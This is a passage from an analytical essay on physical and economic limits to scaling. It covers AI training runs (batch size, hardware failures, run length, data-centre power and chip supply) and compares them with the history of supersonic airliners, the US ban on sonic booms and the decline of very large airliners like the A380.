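The critical batch size, B_crit, rises with the amount of training text. *Power Lines* quotes a fit, from a model with 302 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in which B_crit is 22.91 × D^0.47 for D tokens of text. Model size has little effect, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). For 10 trillion tokens, the fit gives a batch of about 30 million tokens and 340,000 steps, which would take 11 weeks at 20 seconds a step. For 100 trillion tokens, the batch triples, the number of steps more than triples, and the run takes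 nearly nine months. These numbers are only illustrative, because they extrapolate far beyond the very small model used for the fit. They do show that batches grow more slowly than data, so larger runs must either last longer or get through each step faster.

Developers can recover some of the lost time. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size is close to zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run cut the number of steps needed to train a one-billion-parameter model by 43%, with slightly better results. Developers can also exceed the critical size, but the waste grows with the batch, and nobody has published a measurement of how quickly it grows for the largest current models.

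### How often a large cluster breaks down

The average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one interruption about every three hours, or one for every 5.8 years of work by a single GPU.

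The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI puts its computing power at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3. Colossus 2 has fewer than 1.5 million chips because its chips are newer and faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 440,000 chips for the first 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which in proportion gives about 590,000 for the whole site. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a training run on all of them would be interrupted about every five minutes.

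Newer figures include failure rates both below and above Llama 3's. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 40% fewer failures per GPU than in the Llama 3 run. But for 100,000 GPUs they give one failure every 18 minutes, compared with one every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network links alone would cause a first failure within half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, if each link lasted five years on average.

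Developers regularly save the model's state in a checkpoint, so after a failure they lose only the work since the last save and the time it takes to restart. They also keep spare machines ready, because finding a replacement can otherwise take up to five minutes. These methods work well at moderate scale. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 97% over three months for a ByteDance system with 9,600 GPUs.

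They work much less well at 100,000 GPUs, because failures are more frequent and restarts are slower. Opening the network connections alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

At this point a cluster can start to behave like an oversized turbine. Suppose that failures come at random, that each one stops all N chips for a restart of R minutes, and that A is the number of chip-minutes between failures. The cluster makes progress at a given moment only if nothing has failed in the previous R minutes, so its useful work is proportional to

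N × exp(−N × R ÷ A)

The total amount of training done peaks at N = A ÷ R, where the average time between failures equals the time a restart takes. With Meta's figures, A is 1.8 million GPU-minutes, so 10-minute restarts put the peak at 180,000 GPUs. Adding GPUs beyond that would reduce the total. Returns would be poor well before then, since at the peak the cluster is productive only 37% of the time. The formula gives 57% useful time at 100,000 GPUs, compared with 44% from Meta's subtraction, because it counts downtime from overlapping failures only once.

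The peak depends on R, however, which engineers can shorten with software. Salpekar and colleagues changed Meta's system so that only the replica with the fault restarts while the others keep running. In measurements on 98,000 GPUs, the change cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. With the shorter stall, the formula puts the peak at 600,000 GPUs. The evidence that the change preserves the model's quality is weaker, because Meta extrapolated it from tests with 256 GPUs.

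Google has gone further by loosening the ties between replicas. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided a run among several "learners", each with its own copy of the model. A central program collects their updates without waiting for any that are slow or broken. The team simulated the share of a cluster's time that goes to useful work if each chip fails once a year:

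| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, everything stops | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, drops faulty groups of chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A run with eight learners and 1.2 million chips does about as well as a run with one learner and 150,000 chips, so failures in one learner have little effect on the others. The simulation also assumes a high failure rate, nearly six times Llama 3's. At Llama 3's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. At that simulated size, even a single learner that drops faulty chips is productive 80–88% of the time. But the simulation assumes that a cluster can reorganise itself in tens of seconds, and the physical tests used only thousands of chips. Redundancy is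 another option. *SPARe* (2026) models 600,000 H100s and finds that a scheme for sharing out duplicate work improves training time by 40–50% over simpler methods.

The effect of silent errors is harder to estimate. A chip sometimes produces a wrong number without crashing, and training continues with the corrupted result. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two while the company was training its Gemini models. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines after investigations lasting hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. If the rate of these faults grows in proportion to the number of chips, a run on a million chips would have one every few hours, and engineers could not investigate each by hand.

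Breakdowns seem to be a growing problem for AI training, but software has so far limited their effect. A cluster can keep training after losing a replica of the model, whereas a turbine with a cracked blade produces no power. Turbine makers therefore had to wait for stronger metal and better designs.

### The best length for a run

A developer can also enlarge a run by training for longer, but beyond a certain length it is better to start later. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a short run that starts late can overtake a long one that started early with worse technology.

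Suppose that a developer has a fixed release date and commits to its chips and methods on the day the run begins. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L produces a result proportional to

L × exp(−g × L)

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the progress missed by starting early. Their product is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3× a year and computing per dollar 1.35×, for a combined 4.05×. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, so the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

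Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the best length around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

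This is a soft limit. By the same formula, a run of a year achieves 94% of the best result and one of 17 months achieves 74%. Developers can also add new chips partway through, as Epoch notes, which weakens the case for waiting. Competition may favor shorter runs, because a company whose rivals release models every few months has reason to finish sooner. A limit on length can slow the growth of runs only once. Afterwards, growth depends on how much computing power a developer can use at the same time.

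### The largest sites and their electricity

Colossus 2 could already support a much larger run than any known so far. If each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice, the site could complete about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months, which is 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Runs growing 5× a year would reach that size around mid-2027. Completing one in 8.6 months would require the whole site, which SpaceXAI currently shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

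Bigger sites are under construction, but Epoch AI expects none to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site should then reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents and QTS Cedar Rapids 3.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, calculated that on past trends the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Goodnight would be too small for such a run, but Cedar Rapids would be large enough if it opened on time.

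The longer trend is a little less favourable, with the record for computing power at one site growing about 3.3× a year since August 2024. That is slightly below the 3.6× a year that training runs need while they are still getting longer, and well below the 5× they would need once they stop getting longer. These gaps are uncertain because Epoch estimated the trend from only ten record-holders, and its simulations of measurement error gave growth rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

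Electricity is the most common reason sites open late. The record for power at one site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 now has about 1,250 MW for its computers, close to the capacity of the largest American coal-fired unit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

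The American grid is slow to connect anything so large, because the operator must first model how a new power plant or large customer will change power flows and which lines will need upgrading. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. In October 2025, developers were seeking connections in Texas for data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts (GW), while the highest demand recorded on the state's main grid was 85.9 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers file speculative requests in several places at once. By mid-2024, about two thirds of the load requested from one Ohio utility was for sites where the customers did not control the land. The queue therefore overstates the shortage of electricity, but serious projects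 still have to wait in it.

Some companies avoid the wait for grid power by generating their own. When SpaceXAI's first Colossus site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Oracle later ordered a 2,300 MW gas plant in Texas. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1,200 MW plant to run the GPUs it planned to add in 2026. Data centres tend to use small turbines and engines, often below 60 MW, partly because smaller machines need less backup.

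On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with the price of the chips. Pandey and colleagues estimate that small turbines derived from jet engines cost $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt. In mid-2026, Colossus 2 had 946 MW of power for its computers and had cost about $35.8 billion. Allowing 40% more power for cooling and other equipment, turbines for the whole site would cost about $2.3–2.6 billion, or roughly 7% of the site's cost. A gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10–12 billion a year, so opening six months earlier would more than recover the cost of the turbines.

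More money cannot eliminate the wait entirely. Turbines of this type had lead times of 18 to 36 months at the end of 2025, and an air-quality permit can take a year or more. SpaceXAI placed Colossus 2's turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to 3.6 years. Colossus 2 went from land clearing in February 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026.

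Electricity supply has so far only delayed single sites in the United States, but it could cap their size in smaller countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI computing would use about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. A single site whose power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's level would reach 30 GW in just under four years.

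### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place could train a model across several sites. This is difficult with ordinary training because copies of the model exchange updates at every step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps, H, then sends its accumulated changes to be combined with those from the other sites. This cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H, but copies that have trained separately are harder to combine well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) aims to reduce this problem.

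Fast fibre could carry the traffic between sites. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km optical link and found that a single wavelength of light could carry 52 billion update values a second at 16 bits each, or 158 billion at 5 bits. An update for a trillion-parameter model would take 19 seconds at 16 bits and about 6 seconds at 5 bits. The 5-bit transfer would take no more time than one of Meta's training steps, and with DiLoCo the sites would need to exchange updates only once in many steps.

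The precision a large model needs is less certain. Reddy arrived at 5 bits by training a toy network with 22,000 parameters. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated one bit per value early in training, but Reddy did not train it to completion, and the toy network failed at one bit. Some errors were also far more damaging than others. Corrupting one in a million of the bits that set the scale of each block of values ended the language-model run.

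The largest published test of training across distant sites is still small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. The run used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks matched those of a model trained at a single site. Google's model had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the one Meta was training on 32,000 GPUs.

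Companies may have done more training across multiple clusters than they have published. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* stated in 2025 that Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5. In June 2026, Epoch still described training across several linked campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. Both statements can be true if the earlier clusters were close to each other or small by 2026 standards.

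If training across linked sites works at full scale, the limit on any one site will matter much less. OpenAI, for example, uses a site in Abilene, Texas, and shares another in Atlanta with Microsoft. The two sites together have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2. Linking sites would also let a developer use whatever power each location can supply, without waiting for several gigawatts in one place, though the developer would still need the chips.

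### Chip supply and lead times

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of 20.2 million H100s. If that stock grew 2.5× in 2026, in line with quarterly sales, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and Colossus 2 would have 3% of it. If training compute then grew 5× a year without longer runs, while the stock kept growing 2.5× a year, a run's share of the stock would double each year. Starting from a run that used all of Colossus 2, training would need every AI chip in the world in about five years. Long before then, it would compete for the chips that companies need to serve customers and run experiments.

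Chip supply is therefore the firmest of these limits, but it limits how fast training runs can grow, not how large they can get. Successive runs that each used the same share of the world's chips could still grow 2.5× a year for as long as the supply did.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two years, and building a new advanced factory four to five years. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as past growth would suggest.

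So far, construction has gone faster than this estimate assumed. The same analysis projected that Hyperion would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects that in 2028. The analysis also assumed that OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2× a year, while the company's spending on computing was growing 3× a year in late 2026. Neither fact is evidence about the longest lead times, because Hyperion does not depend on an unbuilt chip factory.

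## Airliner speed: the cost of drag and the ban on sonic booms

The largest American coal-fired units stopped growing at about the time their costs stopped falling, so the two are hard to separate. Airliners are a clearer case, because flying kept getting cheaper after aircraft stopped getting faster. Before the Boeing 707, each generation of airliners had been faster than the last. New jets cruise at about the 707's speed, although they burn about 40% less fuel than new jets did around 1970 to carry the same load the same distance.

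| Aircraft | First passenger service | Cruising speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (propellers) | 1936 | about 200 |
| Douglas DC-7 (propellers) | 1953 | about 350 |
| Boeing 707 (jet) | 1958 | 550–600 |
| Concorde (supersonic jet) | 1976 | about 1,350 |
| Current jets | – | 550–600 |

The range for current jets comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). Britain and France's Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound and halved the travel time from New York to London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Only 14 entered airline service, and the last flew in 2003. The only other supersonic airliner, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, had left service twenty years earlier.

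### Drag near the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. In the cold air at cruising altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph, so a jet flying at 560 mph is at Mach 0.85.

At low speeds, pressure waves travel ahead of the aircraft and start moving the air aside before the wing arrives. Near Mach 1, the aircraft almost catches up with those waves. Air passing over the curved top of the wing goes supersonic first, and shock waves (sudden jumps in pressure) form there. Creating them takes energy, so drag rises steeply, starting at about the speed of today's airliners. Swept-back wings delay the rise a little. Beyond that, flying slightly faster burns a lot more fuel and saves only a few minutes. Designers therefore could not raise speed in small steps, as they could with size. A supersonic airliner has to fly well above Mach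 1 to save a worthwhile amount of time.

The standard range equation for a jet in steady cruise gives an idea of the cost:

range = (V ÷ c) × (L ÷ D) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂)

V is the speed, and c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. L ÷ D, the lift-to-drag ratio, is the weight that each unit of thrust can keep in the air. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and their difference is the weight of the fuel burned.

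Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 at Mach 2, compared with about 17 for a cruising Boeing 747. Its engines burned about twice as much fuel per unit of thrust, but it flew 2.4 times as fast, so its V ÷ c was about 20% higher than the 747's. Multiplying V ÷ c by the lift-to-drag ratio gives Concorde about half the 747's figure (1.2 × 7 ÷ 17), so it burned about twice as much fuel to move each tonne of aircraft a given distance.

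Passengers and cargo made up about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for the 747 and 24% for modern jets. Concorde therefore had to lift 3.3 times as much total weight as a 747 for each tonne of payload. Since it also burned twice as much fuel per tonne of total weight, it used 6.7 times as much fuel per tonne of payload. This is near the top of the usual estimate that supersonic travel takes 5–7 times as much fuel as subsonic travel.

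Concorde also had so little range to spare that it could not have crossed the Atlantic with 2% less. About half its takeoff weight was fuel, so W₁ ÷ W₂ was at most about 2. If the structure had come out heavier by 1% of takeoff weight and the designers had cut the fuel by the same amount, the ratio would have fallen to 1 ÷ 0.51 and the range by 3%, too much for an Atlantic crossing. If they had cut the payload instead, Concorde would have lost a sixth of it. A 747 with the same percentage of extra structural weight would have lost a twentieth of its payload.

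### Wings and engines for two speeds

Supersonic aircraft perform badly at the low speeds of takeoff and landing. A thin body with narrow, swept-back wings suits supersonic flight, but such wings produce little lift at landing speed. Concorde's designers chose a slender triangular wing. When the nose was raised, air spiralled over the top of the wing and added lift. The designers could not be sure this would work at full size until the aircraft flew.

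Engines pose a similar problem. Subsonic airliners use high-bypass turbofans, in which a large fan pushes most of the air around the engine's core. Moving a lot of air slowly is quiet and saves fuel, but a wide fan causes too much drag at Mach 2. Concorde used turbojets, which are narrower and send all their air through the core at high speed. They worked well in supersonic cruise but were very loud near airports. Concorde's developers spent millions trying to quiet them, but found that a noise suppressor would reduce the plane's range too much.

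Other parts of the aircraft needed equally unusual solutions. The engine inlets had to slow incoming air by 1,000 mph within 14 feet while keeping the flow smooth. Ordinary trim surfaces would have caused too much drag, so pumps moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced. Flight testing took more than 5,000 hours, over three times as long as the 747's. By 1973, spending had reached about five times the original estimate of £150–170 million.

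The British committee that recommended the project in 1959 expected supersonic travel to cost more at first, but thought better technology would steadily reduce the difference. It thought airlines might buy 150 to 500 aircraft. Technology did improve, but it also made subsonic jets cheaper, so the cost gap did not close. When Concorde entered service, it cost twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate and had about a quarter of the seats, which made it eight times as expensive per seat. If the operating costs were compared by the hour, Concorde's higher speed brings the difference down to a little over three times as much per seat-mile.

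### How much an hour must be worth

A passenger who cares only about time and money should choose the faster flight if an hour is worth more to them than

(supersonic fare − ordinary fare) ÷ hours saved

In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, puts Concorde's eventual fare at $20,000 in 2016 dollars, probably for a return trip. An ordinary flight between New York and London takes 7–8 hours, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026), so halving the time saves up to 4 hours each way, or 8 on a return trip. Ordinary fares vary widely, and those in the table are only illustrative.

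| Ordinary return fare | Extra fare on Concorde | Value of an hour needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $19,000 | $2,375 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $1,875 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,250 |

Even at $1,250 an hour, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and valued travel time at their rate of pay would need to earn $2.5 million a year. Each Concorde had 100 seats to fill. In practice, the threshold was lower because employers paid for some tickets and some passengers bought them for the experience. But passengers can also work or sleep on an ordinary flight, so they do not lose all of those hours. As late as 2003, Concorde's seats were hard to fill even between New York and London.

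Each doubling of speed also saves fewer hours than the last. Over the roughly 3,450 miles between New York and London, going from 300 to 600 mph saves nearly 6 hours, from 600 to 1,200 mph about 3, and from 1,200 to 2,400 mph less than an hour and a half. American researchers who studied far faster airliners in the 1980s found that even a Mach 8 aircraft would spend most of its flight speeding up or slowing down.

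If a ban on supersonic flight over land forces an airliner to fly half its route at ordinary speed, it saves half as much time, so each hour saved has to be worth twice as much to justify the same extra fare. Physics, by contrast, mostly affects the fare.

### Boom tests and the cancelled Boeing 2707

Above Mach 1, shock waves from different parts of an aircraft merge into one at the nose and another at the tail. People on the ground hear them as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, so everyone beneath its path can hear it.

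American officials learned early how people reacted to sonic booms. After tests over St. Louis in 1962, 90% of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35% found them annoying. A bomber that set a speed record between New York and Los Angeles broke windows and prompted more than 10,000 complaints. The FAA then arranged 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City during six months of 1964, as BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes. There, 27% of residents said they could not accept repeated booms. They were a minority, but a supersonic route across the country would have exposed millions of people to booms, possibly many times a day.

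The United States had started its own supersonic airliner programme in 1963, a day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. At the end of 1966, officials chose Boeing's 2707, whose wings would swing outwards for landing and back for supersonic flight. The weight of the swing mechanism would have left the aircraft unable to cross the Atlantic, and bigger engines or wings would have made it heavier still. In 1968, Boeing switched to fixed wings.

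In late 1969, the Department of Transportation told Boeing that the 2707 had to meet an airport noise limit 12 decibels lower than before. Meeting it required heavier engines and a heavier wing. The 2707 was now expected to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production and that the government would have to pay for any further changes. The company had paid for all of the 747's development but had objected to paying a quarter of the 2707's.

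Congress ended the funding in 1971, after environmental groups campaigned against the aircraft and prominent economists expressed doubts about it. The programme had cost more than $800 million and produced a wooden mock-up. The ban on supersonic flight over land came two years later, so it cannot have directly caused the cancellation. But the FAA and President Nixon had been discussing a ban since the late 1960s, so the prospect of one had already made the project less attractive.

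### The 1973 ban and its proposed replacement

The 1973 rule bans civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. In 1978, the agency extended the rule to cover booms that reached the coast from aircraft outside the country flying to or from American airports.

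On 6 June 2025, an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. The agency's proposal, announced on 30 June 2026, would let an aircraft fly faster than sound if its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's boom was about 2 psf, about 18 times that limit. An operator would need the FAA's approval and would have to show, by measurement or modelling, that it could stay within the limit. Once approved, it would not need permission for each flight or area.

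The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 760 mph in mild air near the ground, about 100 mph faster than at cruising height. An aircraft flying at 700 mph is therefore supersonic at cruising height but slower than sound near the ground. Its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air below and do not reach the ground. People there hear only a low rumble, which NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, measured at about the level of background street noise. Boom demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

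The technique also limits the speed. In still air at standard temperatures, the maximum is 760 ÷ 660, or about Mach 1.15. Boom intends its airliner, Overture, to cruise at Mach 1.7, as Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*. Over the 2,500 miles between New York and Los Angeles, leaving out wind, climb and descent, the times would be:

| Speed | Flight time | Time saved |
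|---|---|---|
| 575 mph (ordinary jet) | 4 h 20 min | – |
| 760 mph (Mach cutoff) | 3 h 20 min | 1 hour |
| 1,100 mph (Mach 1.7) | 2 h 15 min | 2 hours |

The proposal would therefore allow only about half the time saving that Overture could offer without a boom limit. Shock waves already form at Mach 1.15, so the aircraft would still face the rise in drag despite the smaller time saving.

The rule would permit flights that make a quieter boom only if the boom met the 0.11 psf limit. NASA built the experimental X-59 to test such booms. Its shape is meant to keep shock waves from merging, and NASA plans to fly it over communities to learn how people respond. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). By the end of October 2026, it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach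 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). The next step is to measure its sound.

The FAA will need a separate rule for noise at takeoff and landing, and it does not expect any manufacturer to apply to certify an aircraft based on the boom rule alone. The agency aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, and the ban remains in force until then. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports that a bill on supersonic flight had passed the House of Representatives by early June.

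### Physics or law?

Boom Supersonic blames the ban for much of the stagnation and suspects that its real purpose was to protect American manufacturers from Concorde. The company argues that regulators would have limited noise rather than speed if noise had been their concern.

The FAA's 1973 explanation is reasonable, since a noise limit needs an agreed number and a way to enforce it. Complaints about American military aircraft had also begun in the 1950s, long before Concorde existed. And in 1978 the FAA exempted existing Concordes from airport noise limits it imposed on other supersonic aircraft, which would be odd if it wanted to exclude them. Protectionism may still have made the ban easier to adopt, but this evidence does not suggest it was the main reason.

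Concorde's finances are stronger evidence that the ban was not decisive. The two airlines that flew it, British Airways and Air France, lost money on their Concordes in nearly every one of the first five years, even excluding the cost of the aircraft. British Airways used each one for an average of 2.6 hours a day, though it had expected 7.5. Only the London to New York route made money, although supersonic flight over the ocean was legal. British Airways eventually made a profit, excluding the purchase price and development costs, by dropping its other scheduled routes and raising fares.

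Critics of the ban can reply that Concorde would have sold better with access to overland routes. A larger fleet would have spread the cost of spare parts and maintenance, and perhaps paid for an improved version. That might have reduced the losses, but each aircraft would still have burned the same amount of fuel, which had become much more expensive after the 1973 oil crisis.

The Tu-144 is a partial test of what would have happened without a ban. The Soviet government wanted a fast way to cross its own territory, and Aeroflot, the state airline, flew the aircraft over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata. It still proved too expensive to run. But the Tu-144 was a poor example of a supersonic airliner, and a better one might have done better on the same route. It needed afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust, throughout supersonic flight, whereas Concorde did not use them in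 cruise. Its range was at first only 1,600 miles, and the cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other.

NASA tried again in the 1990s, with a research programme for a 300-seat airliner flying at Mach 2.4. The planners assumed that it would fly supersonically only over water, so their plans already accounted for the boom ban. The programme ended in 1999 because the aircraft struggled to match the seat costs of subsonic jets and could not meet the airport noise limits likely to apply when it entered service. Those limits, which are also law, may have been a greater obstacle to large supersonic airliners than the boom ban, because they apply on every route.

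Boom itself calls Concorde's economics unworkable and thinks the 2707 would have been worse. Its better argument is about business jets, which would be a natural place to start because they are easier to make quiet and their buyers will pay for speed. But 75% of the miles they fly are over land. Boom says Dassault, Gulfstream and Cessna all studied supersonic business jets and decided they made no sense while the ban lasted. If so, the ban may have kept manufacturers from improving the technology on small aircraft before attempting large ones.

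Physics and cost are enough to explain why Concorde and the 2707 failed as businesses. The ban better explains why nobody has since built a smaller supersonic aircraft for civilian passengers, although that argument comes largely from a company that would benefit from repeal.

### What repeal could reveal

Boom says it can now make a profit at business-class fares with Overture, its planned aircraft with 60–80 seats and no afterburners. If so, business-class passengers would pay nothing extra for the hours saved, and the comparison of fare with time saved, which counted against Concorde, would favour Overture. Boom estimates a market for more than 1,000 of the aircraft even if the overland ban stays. Overture has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026).

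Boom is still at an early stage of developing its own engine, which it began after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other large manufacturers declined to take part. It first ran a prototype of the engine's core on 21 November 2026 and plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying Overture will miss its 2029 delivery date. Boom also plans to use the core in a 42 MW gas turbine for data centres and deliver the first ones in mid-2027, so demand for AI may help pay for the airliner.

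A successful Overture on Atlantic routes would be evidence that supersonic flight had become cheaper, but not that the ban had held it back, because those routes were always open. Supersonic business jets flying overland would be a better test of the ban's effect. If several manufacturers launched them soon after a final rule, that would support Boom's account of the past fifty years.

If nobody did, the result would be harder to interpret, because under the proposed limit most aircraft would save only an hour on a cross-country flight, and manufacturers would still face airport noise rules and restrictions in other countries. A fairer test would require a rule that allowed quiet booms at full supersonic speed. The FAA says it needs more research before it can decide on one, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, does not expect to complete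 its own standard until 2031.

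## Airliners, tankers and wind turbines: limits set by ports, customers and suppliers

The largest airliner, the Airbus A380, entered service in 2007, long after airliners had stopped getting faster. Airbus stopped making it because almost no airline wanted more, and delivered the last one in 2021. The aircraft worked well, but airports had to rebuild gates and taxiways for it, and few routes had enough passengers to fill it.

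A large machine can lose to a smaller one even when it costs less per unit of capacity, because its owner earns money only from the capacity that customers use:

cost per unit used = cost per unit of capacity ÷ share of capacity used

Suppose a 500-seat aircraft costs 15% less per seat than a 300-seat one. If the smaller aircraft flies 85% full, with 255 passengers, the larger one needs about 361 passengers, or 72% of its seats filled, to match the smaller one's cost per passenger. An airline that cannot find another 106 people for the same flight should buy the smaller aircraft.

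The equation leaves out other people's spending. The buyer of a larger aircraft, ship or turbine depends on airports, harbours and crane owners to enlarge their own equipment, and they may have little reason to do so.

### The A380 and the twin-engine jet

Wilson measures an airliner's capacity by multiplying the number of passengers it carries by its range. By that measure, capacity grew ninefold in the 25 years between the Boeing 707 and the 747-300, but the A380 added only 20% in the next 24 years. With the densest possible seating, the A380's lead over the 747-300 would have been about 60%, but no airline fitted that many seats.

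Airport standards group aircraft by wingspan. Most versions of the 747 fit the class for spans below 65 m, but the A380's span is almost 80 m, so it needs wider gates and more space between taxiways. Many airports also added boarding bridges for its upper deck. Boeing's newer 777X avoids much of this trouble because its wingtips fold up on the ground, which brings its span under 65 m.

Runway length also limits where large aircraft can fly. In *Scaling the Offshore Wind Industry and Optimizing Turbine Size*, Musial (2024) uses jumbo jets as a warning to the wind industry, noting that they need more than 3,000 m of runway, while a Boeing 737 can take off from less than 1,800 m. Smaller aircraft can therefore serve regional airports, where many passengers want to go.

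Twin-engine jets made it easier to avoid the big hubs. American rules long kept most twins within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. Regulators relaxed the limit from 1985 as engines became more reliable, letting twins fly most ocean routes. If ten cities on each side of an ocean send their passengers through two hubs, everyone shares one crossing, and a very large aircraft can fill up. Direct flights between every pair of cities would spread the same passengers over 100 routes. Many of those routes would have too few passengers for any airliner, but each one that a twin can serve takes passengers away from the hubs.

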